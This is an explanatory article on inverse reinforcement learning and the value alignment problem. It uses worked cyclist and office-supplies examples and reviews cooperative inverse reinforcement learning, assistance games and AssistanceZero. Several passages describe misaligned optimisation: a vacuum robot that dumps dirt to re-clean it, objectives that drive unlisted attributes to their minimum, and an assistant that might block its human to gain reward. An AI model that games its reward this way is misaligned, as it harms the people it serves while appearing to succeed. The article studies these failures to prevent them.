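# Inferring how people weigh competing costs: inverse reinforcement learning and the value alignment problem for robots

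## Multi-attribute costs and how choices reveal their weights

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a numerical reward for a machine's actions, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. IRL starts with observed behaviour, usually a person's, and searches for a reward that would account for it. Engineers use it mainly to teach robots tasks whose aims are hard to put into numbers.

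The aims are hard to put into numbers largely because people want several things at once. A driver wants to arrive soon, keep a safe gap and avoid braking hard, and will give up a little of one for a little of another. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng) gives driving as an example of a task where it may be difficult to write down exactly how such aims trade off. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early project in which researchers recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 quantities from recorded flights, then used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Setting 24 weights by hand would have taken a great deal of trial and error.

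### Attributes, weights and trade-off rates

An attribute is one measurable thing a person may care about in an outcome, such as minutes spent or litres of fuel burned. Robotics papers call it a feature. A weight is the number that fixes how much one unit of an attribute adds to the total cost. Together they make a multi-attribute cost function, most often a weighted sum:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

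Each x is the amount of one attribute, and each w is its weight. A reward function is the cost function with its sign reversed, so minimising cost is the same as maximising reward. The ratio of two weights is the trade-off rate between their attributes. If a minute has weight 1 and a near-collision has weight 3, the person will accept up to three extra minutes to avoid one near-collision.

Nobody supposes that people do this sum in their heads. The claim is weaker: their choices come out as though they did. Even the weaker claim can be false, and multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision analysis that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), has a test for it. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's ranking of options that differ only in that group stays the same whatever the level of the other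 attributes. When this holds for every possible group, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. With three or more attributes, and some technical conditions such as continuity, a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, then represents the person's preferences. (Two attributes need a further condition on how trade-offs line up.)

That is not yet a weighted sum, because each term might be a curve, as it would be for someone who doesn't mind the first five minutes of delay but resents the next five. A weighted sum also requires a constant trade-off rate, so that the fortieth minute counts as much as the first. This is often a fair approximation over a narrow range of outcomes, but usually not over a wide one.

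Preferential independence fails in ordinary cases. Suppose a commuter can walk to work or wait for a tram. On a dry morning she prefers a 10-minute walk with no wait to a 2-minute walk with a 10-minute wait under a shelter. In heavy rain she prefers the reverse. If an analyst lists three attributes, minutes walked, minutes waited and millimetres of rain, then the rain term is the same for both options and cancels. The weighted sum therefore ranks them the same way in all weather, and no choice of weights can reproduce her preferences. If the analyst replaces rainfall with "minutes walked in the rain", a weighted sum works again. Much of the skill in applying IRL lies in choosing attributes for which a weighted sum closely approximates people's preferences.

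### Two choices

Suppose a person cycles to work, cares only about minutes and near-collisions, and knows what each path will bring. On Monday they take a path of 12 minutes with 1 near-collision over one of 8 minutes with 3. Write w₁ for the weight of a minute and w₂ for the weight of a near-collision. If the person picked the cheaper path, then

12w₁ + w₂ ≤ 8w₁ + 3w₂, which simplifies to w₂ ≥ 2w₁.

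They gave up four minutes to avoid two near-collisions, so a near-collision costs them at least 2 minutes. On Tuesday they take a path of 10 minutes with 2 near-collisions over one of 15 minutes with 1:

10w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ 15w₁ + w₂, which simplifies to w₂ ≤ 5w₁.

They declined to spend five minutes to avoid one near-collision, so avoiding one is worth at most five minutes to them. Together, the two choices put their trade-off rate between two and five minutes per near-collision.

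On a chart with w₁ along one axis and w₂ along the other, each point represents a possible person. Monday's choice rules out everyone on one side of the line w₂ = 2w₁, and Tuesday's rules out everyone on the far side of the line w₂ = 5w₁. What remains is a wedge with its point at the origin. Most of IRL repeats this geometry in more dimensions. With three attributes, each choice cuts the space of weights in half along a plane, and with more than three, along a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in higher dimensions. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use this geometry in a method that generates pairs of options for a person to compare, picking each pair so that the answer will cut the remaining region roughly in half. For the cyclist, a good next question would be 15 minutes with 1 near-collision against 8 minutes with 3, which splits the interval at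 3.5. Five well-placed questions would shrink a gap of 3 minutes to about 6 seconds.

An observer who only watches cannot control which paths the city offers the cyclist. If the fast path is also the safe one, the observer learns nothing from the cyclist's choice about how they weigh speed against safety.

The inference also depends heavily on the list of attributes. Suppose Monday's longer path runs along a river, and the view is worth 3 minutes to the cyclist. The true comparison is then 9w₁ + w₂ against 8w₁ + 3w₂, and the lower bound on the weight of a near-collision falls from 2 minutes to half a minute. An analyst who left out the river would attribute the choice entirely to caution, when it was partly due to the view.

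### From single choices to sequences of actions

A real journey is a chain of small decisions, each of which changes what is possible next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In Arora and Doshi's definition it has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations a person can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
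- a reward function;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the cyclist, a state might be a junction and its traffic, an action might be a turn, and the transition function might give the chance that a car pulls out.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt. Each step of a trajectory adds some amount to each attribute, and summing these amounts over all the steps gives the attribute totals. A trip that ends needs no discounting, so the totals for Monday's ride are still 12 minutes and 1 near-collision, and its cost is still 12w₁ + w₂. The two-path arithmetic therefore also works for sequences, with totals in place of single amounts.

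A person's trajectory depends partly on chance. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write its probability as the product of the probability of the starting state and, for every step, the probability that the policy picks the action taken and the probability that this action leads to the next state. Only the policy's probabilities depend on the person's weights. If a cyclist has a near-collision because a car door flew open, that isn't evidence that the cyclist puts little weight on avoiding collisions.

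For this reason the theory works with expected totals, the average amount of each attribute that a policy would incur over many attempts. Arora and Doshi show that the value of a policy, meaning its expected cumulative reward, is the sum of these expected totals, each multiplied by its weight. An observer without access to the policy estimates the totals by averaging over the available demonstrations. The formula is convenient, but it adds an assumption that was absent from the example of the two paths. Someone who minimises expected cost in this form is indifferent between one certain near-collision and an even chance of two or none, and many people are not.

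### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, in *Learning agents for uncertain environments*. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment, including its body. Russell was thinking of animals as well as machines. According to Arora and Doshi, he hoped for computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify directly.

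Russell argued for inferring the reward rather than copying the behaviour because a reward transfers better to new conditions than a policy does. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2021) illustrates this with a five-state example. From the starting state, one action leads straight to a state with a reward of 1 at every step for ever. The other leads to a halfway state, from which the agent can move on to a state with a reward of 2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.6, the longer route is better, with a value of 1.8 against 1.5. If the first move of the longer route fails half the time, so that the agent has to try again, its value drops to about 1.3 and the short route is better. The best action has changed although the rewards have not, so a learner that had copied the original action would now be wrong, while one that had recovered the rewards could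 work out the new answer.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turned the problem into mathematics. They treated three cases: the observer knows the entire policy and the states are few enough to list; the observer knows the entire policy but the states may be infinite in number; and, more realistically, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. For a short list of states they derived an exact condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out. Label the person's action in every state as action 1. The behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

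(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

R is the list of rewards, one per state, and I is the identity matrix. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of transition probabilities under action 1 and action a. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the reward there plus the discounted reward of everything that follows if the person carries on as usual. Multiplying this by P₁ − Pₐ gives the average advantage, one step ahead, of the person's action over action a. The condition is that this advantage is never negative. Each inequality is linear in R, so it cuts the space of possible rewards along a plane through the origin, just as Monday's choice cut the space of weights.

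A table with one reward per state does not work for a car, whose position and speed vary continuously. Ng and Russell therefore wrote the reward as a weighted sum of attributes of the state, which left one unknown per attribute instead of one per state. According to Shi and Knox, Ng and Russell held that linear rewards are necessary for feasible computation and generally sufficient, because any nonlinearity can be built into the attributes, as with the minutes walked in the rain. The linear form also let them test the inequalities on a representative subset of states and penalize violations when no weights satisfied every inequality. The more basic reason for using it is that the value of a policy is itself linear in the weights, so linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can find them.

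Calling the linear form "necessary" is now out of date. In 2018, The Gradient cited several projects that used neural networks to represent the reward. But the linear form still lets us read a trade-off rate directly from it, which matters more here than its speed. A neural network may predict the cyclist's choices better yet contain no single number for how many minutes the cyclist would give up to avoid a near-collision.

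### People who don't always pick the better option

So far we have assumed that the person never makes a mistake. On Wednesday the cyclist, late and flustered, takes a path of 9 minutes with 2 near-collisions over one of 10 minutes with 1. Taken at face value, this choice implies that they would accept at most 1 extra minute to avoid a near-collision, whereas Monday's choice implied at least 2. No trade-off rate fits both choices, so the wedge is empty.

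The usual repair is the noisy-rational choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often, but not always. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, give the basic form from research on risky choice: the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. In terms of cost, and with a rationality coefficient β that sets how reliably the person picks the better option, the probability of choosing A over B is

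P(A) = exp(−βC(A)) / [exp(−βC(A)) + exp(−βC(B))].

On Monday, with weights of 1 and 3 and a coefficient β of 1, the path taken costs 12 + 3 = 15 and the path refused costs 8 + 9 = 17. The rule gives the lower-cost path a probability of exp(−15)/(exp(−15) + exp(−17)) = 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. With β = 0 the probability is 0.5, and with β = 2 it is about 0.98. Maximum entropy IRL extends the same exponential rule from pairs of options to whole trajectories.

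Under this model, a choice makes weights more or less likely instead of ruling them out. With the weight of a minute and β both fixed at 1, the probabilities of the first two choices are as follows.

| Weight of a near-collision | Monday's choice | Tuesday's choice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
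| 6 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

At each of the old limits, 2 and 5, one of the choices has even odds. Weights outside the limits are still possible but less likely. Wednesday's slip, which had ruled out every weight, now has a probability of about 0.12 at a weight of 3, so it is surprising but possible.

Interactive systems commonly assume, as this formula does, that people are rational with some randomness added. Ho and Griffiths say plainly that the rationality assumption is false, since psychologists have documented systematic departures from it since the 1970s. They report a test on choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. Given all the data, an unconstrained neural network predicted people's choices better than every classic theory, including the version in which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. A model that mixed the classic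 theories did just as well as the network with far less data. The noisy-rational model is therefore a useful first approximation, but its errors are systematic. This makes IRL harder, because an observer who sees only the choice may be unable to tell an unusual preference from a systematic mistake.

### What even perfect evidence leaves open

If a person never errs, multiplying both of their weights by ten makes every path cost ten times as much, but the lowest-cost path stays the same, so their choices don't change. Behaviour therefore determines the ratios of the weights but not their size. For this reason, Shi and Knox treat a set of weights as a direction, a point on a sphere of radius 1, which leaves one fewer unknown than there are attributes.

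Arora and Doshi describe a broader ambiguity, in which an MDP's optimal policy stays the same if the reward is multiplied by a positive number and a constant is added. Adding a constant is harmless when every trajectory has the same length or the process never ends. But in a task that ends on arrival, an extra cost per step penalizes slowness and can change which path the cyclist prefers. Because of these ambiguities, Arora and Doshi advise against judging an IRL method by how close its learned reward is to the true one. They prefer to measure how much value, under the true reward, is lost by following the learned policy instead of the person's own. This requires knowing the true reward, so it is possible only in tests where the experimenters chose the reward.

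In the noisy-rational model, the size of the weights does matter, since bigger weights mean bigger differences in cost and fewer mistakes. But the weights enter the formula only multiplied by β, so a person with weights 1 and 3 and a coefficient of 2 behaves exactly like one with weights 2 and 6 and a coefficient of 1, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Noise also helps narrow down the trade-off rate. A perfect optimiser who faced Monday's and Tuesday's choices a thousand times would make the same picks every time, so an observer could still only place the rate between 2 and 5. A noisy chooser who took the better path 88% of the time in each case would reveal that both differences in cost, multiplied by β, are about 2. This gives two equations in two unknowns, which put the rate at 3. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumed shape of the noise, so it is unreliable if that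 assumption is wrong.

At the other limit, every weight is zero. All paths then cost the same, so any behaviour is optimal. This zero reward satisfies the condition for optimal behaviour, (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, because both sides are zero, and it is the only solution that fits the cyclist's choices on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday together. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the general problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

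Excluding a reward of zero doesn't help much, because nearly flat rewards do almost as badly. Melo and Lopes gave a learner one demonstrated action, taken at the halfway state. It learned a reward of 1 in every state except the one the demonstrator had avoided, where the reward was slightly lower. That reward left the learner indifferent between actions at the starting state, where the true reward clearly favoured one.

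Ng and Russell added a preference among the explanations. Of all the rewards that make the behaviour optimal, they looked for one that separates the person's action from the next best by as wide a margin as possible, within a limit on the size of the rewards. They also added a penalty for large rewards, which pushes most entries to zero and leaves a simpler answer. These are sensible heuristics, as Ng and Russell themselves called them, but they are not evidence about the person. Suppose we apply the margin idea to the cyclist's first two choices, with both weights between 0 and 1. Maximising the sum of the two margins gives a weight of 0.5 per minute and 1 per near-collision, so a near-collision counts as much as 2 minutes, and Monday's choice becomes a tie. Maximising the smaller of the two margins gives weights of a third and 1, so a near-collision counts as much as 3 minutes. The cyclist's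 choices are the same in both cases, so the difference in trade-off rates comes from the analyst's choice of what to maximise.

The noisy-rational model handles the zero reward better, making it a poor explanation of the choices instead of a perfect one. If nothing matters, every choice is a coin toss, and the probability of seeing both Monday's and Tuesday's choices is 0.25, compared with 0.78 for weights of 1 and 3. Ramachandran and Amir combined such evidence with prior knowledge to get a probability distribution over rewards, an approach known as Bayesian IRL. A few choices still provide only limited evidence. If we add Wednesday's slip and keep the weights at 1 and 3, the best-fitting coefficient drops to about 0.35, and the three choices together have a probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for coin-tossing.

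## Why inferring a person's weights is called a value alignment problem

A robot that plans with inferred weights will follow them just as closely if they are wrong. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that anyone who relies on a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with this warning and calls the underlying difficulty the value alignment problem. Stuart Russell, who had posed the inverse problem in 1998, is a co-author.

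Their argument starts from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the engineer fixes the objective. If the objective is wrong, the machine cannot detect the mistake, because the objective is its only measure of success. They use an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a vacuum-cleaning robot earns a reward whenever it cleans up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt it has collected and clean it up again. A more capable robot would only do this faster. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that helped to fund the paper, hosts a project abstract that makes the general point that better decisions may produce worse outcomes when a machine's objective is misaligned.

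They therefore propose leaving the objective open. The machine's task is to act in the person's interest, but it starts out uncertain about what that involves, so it treats the person's behaviour as evidence. IRL is the method for interpreting that evidence. The weights are the part of the purpose that the engineer could not write down, so estimating them is part of the value alignment problem.

The engineer could improve the objective, for instance by penalizing the vacuum cleaner for every spill. That would deal with the spills, but the objective would still omit any attributes that nobody thought to list.

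### What happens to attributes that an objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about L attributes and a robot whose objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. They measure attributes so that more is always better. Increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps raising its objective for as long as it can.

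Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the world would not yet have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four levels. The squares of these levels can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The objective includes only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 and rise together, that diversity and well-being start at 7, and that no level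 can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises all the way, while the true value rises to 20 and then drops to 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the objective, and each one ended in a loss.

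With floors at zero, the damage is limited. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. For any level of value, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute then guarantees that the robot ends up below that level. Roughly, the conditions require that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, this holds when each further unit of an attribute adds less value than the last for the resource it uses.

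A weighted sum does not meet this condition if the resource limit is also a weighted sum. Giving up diversity for revenue is then either always worth it or never worth it, and an objective that omits diversity may do no harm. The guarantee of harm comes from curvature, so it applies to people whose preferences a weighted sum approximates only over a narrow range. A powerful optimiser is likely to leave that range.

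The example also suggests that revising the objective could prevent harm. At the start, the resource needed for one more unit of well-being could instead produce about seven units of revenue, so the designers put the right attributes into the objective. At the midpoint, all four attributes are equally worthwhile uses of the resource, and beyond it the same objective does harm. Someone able to revise the objective would have stopped pursuing it there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result for a person who keeps updating the objective to list whichever attributes currently matter most for the resource they use. Every step is then an improvement, provided that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the person's revisions. If the robot might waste resources, the only instruction that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once. They also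 consider a robot that holds every omitted attribute constant. This avoids the loss, but they concede that it is hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

A small error in a reward can be as bad as an omission. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of a machine with a goal worth a large amount M and an intermediate state that is useful only as a means to it. After reaching the goal, the machine must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the machine's reward is correct except that it assigns the intermediate state a value of M/20, the best policy under that reward is to stay in the intermediate state and never reach the goal. An observer of human behaviour could easily make this kind of error, because people spend much of their time on things they value only as means, such as going to a cupboard for supplies.

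### Serving a person's reward without adopting it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in a simple proposal for solving the alignment problem, in which the robot uses IRL to infer someone's reward and then optimises it.

The first concerns whose reward it is. People's behaviour, especially in the morning, shows that they want coffee. A robot can learn this with IRL, but if it adopts the reward as its own it will want coffee too, and may compete with its owner for the last cup. What the owner needs is a robot that fetches coffee for the owner. They therefore give the robot one objective that never changes, which is to maximise the person's reward. Only its estimate of that reward changes. A robot that has learned that our cyclist would give up three minutes to avoid a near-collision should use that rate to plan the cyclist's routes; it has no minutes of its own to save. (Whether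 people trust a robot more when it uses their weights is a separate question, which researchers have tested with a search mission that trades health against time.)

The second flaw is harder to fix. Standard IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as though no robot were there, but watching someone work efficiently is often a poor way to learn. Someone who makes a cup of coffee quickly doesn't show where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has stood on the heat too long. A good teacher would point these out, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL has no place for such teaching or questions, because the robot only watches while the person does the task.

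### The cooperative game

Their alternative is a game for two players, a human and a robot. It extends the Markov decision process with a second set of actions and a hidden parameter, θ, that describes what the person wants. The right-hand column shows the form each part takes in their small example, where a person and a robot make office supplies.

| Part | Meaning | Office supplies |
|---|---|---|
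| S | the states of the world | paperclips owned, staples owned, round number |
| Aᴴ | the person's actions | make 2 staples, one of each, or 2 paperclips |
| Aᴿ | the robot's actions | make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and both actions | the new items join the stock and the round ends |
| Θ | the possible values of θ; only the person sees the true one | any number from 0 to 1 |
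| R | the reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip, 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | the probabilities of starting states and values of θ, which both players know | every θ equally likely |
| γ | the discount factor | 1 in the arithmetic below |

At every step, the person and the robot see the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. A better-informed robot earns more reward for both, so they benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns, even though the game has no explicit rules for either.

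Problems with two decision-makers who hold different information are usually very hard to solve, and the computing time for general methods can grow doubly exponentially. Here only θ is private, and it never changes. This lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The person applies the rule to their own θ, and the coordinator updates the probability of each θ from what the person did. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state.

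The hidden state combines the state of the world with θ, so 100 world states and 10 values of θ make 1,000 combinations. An optimal robot needs only the current state of the world and its belief, which is the probability it gives to each θ, so it does not have to remember the history of the game.

The problem is still difficult. If the person has three actions and θ can take 10 values, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. Using a coordinator also assumes that the players can agree on a complete strategy beforehand, but, as the paper acknowledges, nobody can program the person to follow one.

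### Two staples or one of each

The office-supplies game has two rounds. The person acts in the first while the robot watches, and the robot acts alone in the second. Suppose θ is 0.48, which means the person slightly prefers staples.

A person who thinks only of the immediate reward makes 2 staples, worth 2 × 0.52 = 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot assumes the person chose the option with the higher immediate reward, so it infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. On that estimate, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. At the true θ, those staples are worth 46.8, and adding the person's 2 staples brings the total to 47.84.

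If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51. The person gives up 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second.

The same comparison shows exactly who should teach. Making 2 staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 51 of each, which are worth 51 whatever θ is. The second is at least as good when

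92(1− θ) ≤ 51, which simplifies to θ ≥ 41/92, or about 0.446.

On the paperclip side, the condition is 92θ ≤ 51, or θ ≤ 51/92, about 0.554. A person whose θ lies between these limits should make one of each, whereas someone who only wants the immediate reward would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that knows about the new rule has no reason to respond differently, because its average estimate of θ is still 0.5 after one of each and about 0.22 after 2 staples, which still favours 90 staples. Each player's policy is therefore the best reply to the other's.

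The example proves that acting like an expert can be the wrong way to teach, but the gain from teaching is small. Only 11% of the possible values of θ lie between the limits, and averaged over all possible values, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.3.

The robot's turn also shows that uncertainty makes a robot more careful only while it can still learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once a robot in such a game acts alone and receives no more evidence, its best policy is the one that suits its average estimate. A robot that thinks θ could be anything from 0 to 0.5 therefore behaves exactly like one that is certain θ is 0.25.

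### Do people teach?

In the same paper, simulated demonstrators steered a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there. The instructive one also visited the other good areas, giving up some reward to follow a path whose attribute totals better reflected the true weights. Across 500 random sets of weights, with 3 or 10 attributes, a robot running maximum entropy IRL did better on every measure after the instructive demonstrations. It learned most when it was set to assume a moderately reliable demonstrator. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and if it assumed perfection, too many sets of weights predicted the same path. This shows that teaching would help, but the demonstrators were programs rather than people.

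In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested people and modelled a teacher in three steps. The model first uses the noisy-rational rule to calculate how likely someone just doing the task would be to take each path under each possible reward. It then applies Bayes' rule to find what an observer would conclude from each path. Finally, it makes the teacher favour paths that lead the observer to the true reward. The same logic explains why 2, 18 and 202 illustrate even numbers better than 2, 2 and 2.

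In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half had to reach the right goal, and the other half had to show a partner which goal it was. Some routes to two of the goals seemed to lead elsewhere for several steps. People who had to show a partner the goal took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

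The second experiment is closer to inferring weights. Orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe or cost 2 points, and 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were showing took detours over several safe colours and went back and forth between them, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard IRL algorithm, which did not model teaching, recovered the colours' weights more accurately from their paths than from the others'.

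These people taught because the experimenters asked them to and paid them for their partner's success. Their detours also did not lower their scores, since the two groups earned the same total. The experiment shows that people teach when they give up almost nothing by doing so, but not whether they would teach in the office-supplies game, where the teacher has to accept a lower immediate reward.

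Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, showed the colour-tile paths to a new group of people, who had to judge which colours were safe. Paths from the showing group raised the odds of a correct judgement by about half. Telling observers that the demonstrator meant to communicate raised the odds by about another 14%. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the demonstrator did.

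### A robot that expects a lesson

A robot could still gain from expecting to be taught, but this leads to a regress in which the robot reasons about a person who reasons about the robot, and so on. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, stop the regress by looking for a rule for the person and a rule for the robot that are consistent with each other. The person picks actions by the noisy-rational rule, where the value of an action includes its effect on the robot's belief. The robot updates its belief assuming that the person follows that rule.

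In their kitchen example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits. A robot that uses standard IRL learns too little from this to work out the recipe. A robot that expects the person to teach it infers from the same action that they want soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to show it.

With four possible recipes, the team cooked the right meal this often:

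| Person's rationality coefficient β | Standard IRL | Teaching person, robot that expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gap is large, but the experiment used simulated people who followed the same formula the robot assumed. A real person might follow another convention, and Fisac and colleagues point out that more than one can be consistent. For example, suppose a person has a red button and a blue button for requesting red and blue objects. The team can still work well if each button means the opposite colour, as long as both the person and the robot know this.

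Their solution also assumes that the person knows what the robot currently believes. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, Li, Shi and colleagues drop this assumption in modeling the person. Their simulated person keeps a set of guesses about the robot's belief and reweights them after each of the robot's actions, but the robot still plans as though the person's guess were correct. The researchers report better alignment than three earlier methods in two test settings, though their method breaks down when the person's choices are close to random.

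### Assistance games at scale

Researchers now often call these cooperative problems assistance games. Most earlier studies solved games with about ten possible rewards or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a far larger one in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the blueprint, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

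A popular reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped a little. But they warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building. As in the coffee problem, the assistant would have a reward of its own.

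Their successful method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search procedure based on AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess, then uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves and choose among them. With a simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper cut them only to 241.

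The assistants' usefulness depended heavily on which simulated person they trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people. Two simply maximised reward, one of them in a way that approximates the noisy-rational model. These two predicted real players' moves much worse than models trained on recordings of people, and the assistants that trained with them were the least useful. The best assistants trained with a model that combined imitation of real players with planning. These results are a reason for caution about IRL methods that use the noisy-rational model.

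In a test, 16 people each built the same house alone and with three helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

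Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions and the user's task as the hidden parameter. They argue that such a model would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, whereas the dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), discourages them by rewarding single answers that people rate highly. They did not test this plan or compare AssistanceZero with the full version of RLHF in Minecraft.

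The Minecraft game has an enormous number of goals but a very simple reward, in which every block counts the same. The participants had the blueprint in front of them. The assistant had to work out which house the person wanted, but it never had to work out how much of one thing they would give up for another.

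## A search mission that trades health against time

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and two colleagues, 2023) uses a task in which the goal is clear and only the trade-off between health and time is unknown. A student plays a soldier who searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. Before each site, a drone reports the chance of a threat inside, and a second system, which the researchers call the robot, recommends whether to send in an armoured robot for protection. Deploying the armoured robot takes about 15 seconds. Going in without it is faster, but the soldier loses 5 points of health if a gunman is inside. The student makes every final decision.

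In one of the experiments, participants had 25 minutes per mission and met threats at 23 of the 40 sites, according to *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a companion chapter by Bhat, Lyons and the same two colleagues. Using the armoured robot at every site would take 10 of those minutes, and never using it would reduce health by 115 points.

The reward has two attributes:

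R = −w × (health cost) − (1 − w) × (time cost).

Because the weights sum to one, w, the weight on health, is the only unknown. In the chapter's simulations, an unprotected encounter with a threat costs 10 units of health and a deployment costs 10 units of time. If the chance of a threat is p, going in unprotected has an expected cost of 10wp, and sending the armoured robot costs 10(1 − w). The armoured robot is therefore the better choice when

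p > (1 − w)/w.

Someone with a weight of 0.75 should use the armoured robot whenever the chance of a threat exceeds a third, and someone with a weight of 0.6 whenever it exceeds two thirds. With a weight of 0.5, the chance would have to exceed 1, so the armoured robot is never worth the wait. Someone with that weight minds an injury no more than a short delay, even though 0.5 looks neutral.

### From a prior to a posterior

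The robot estimates w with Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They kept a probability for every candidate reward, instead of choosing one of the many that fit, and updated those probabilities in three steps.

1. The prior gives each candidate a probability before the observer has seen any behaviour. It can be uniform, or it can favour rewards that are common in similar problems.
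2. The likelihood is the probability of the observed action under each candidate. Ramachandran and Amir used the noisy-rational rule, applied to the long-run value of the action. They also assumed that the person's policy stays the same throughout, so the likelihoods of successive actions multiply.
3. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. It then serves as the prior for the next action.

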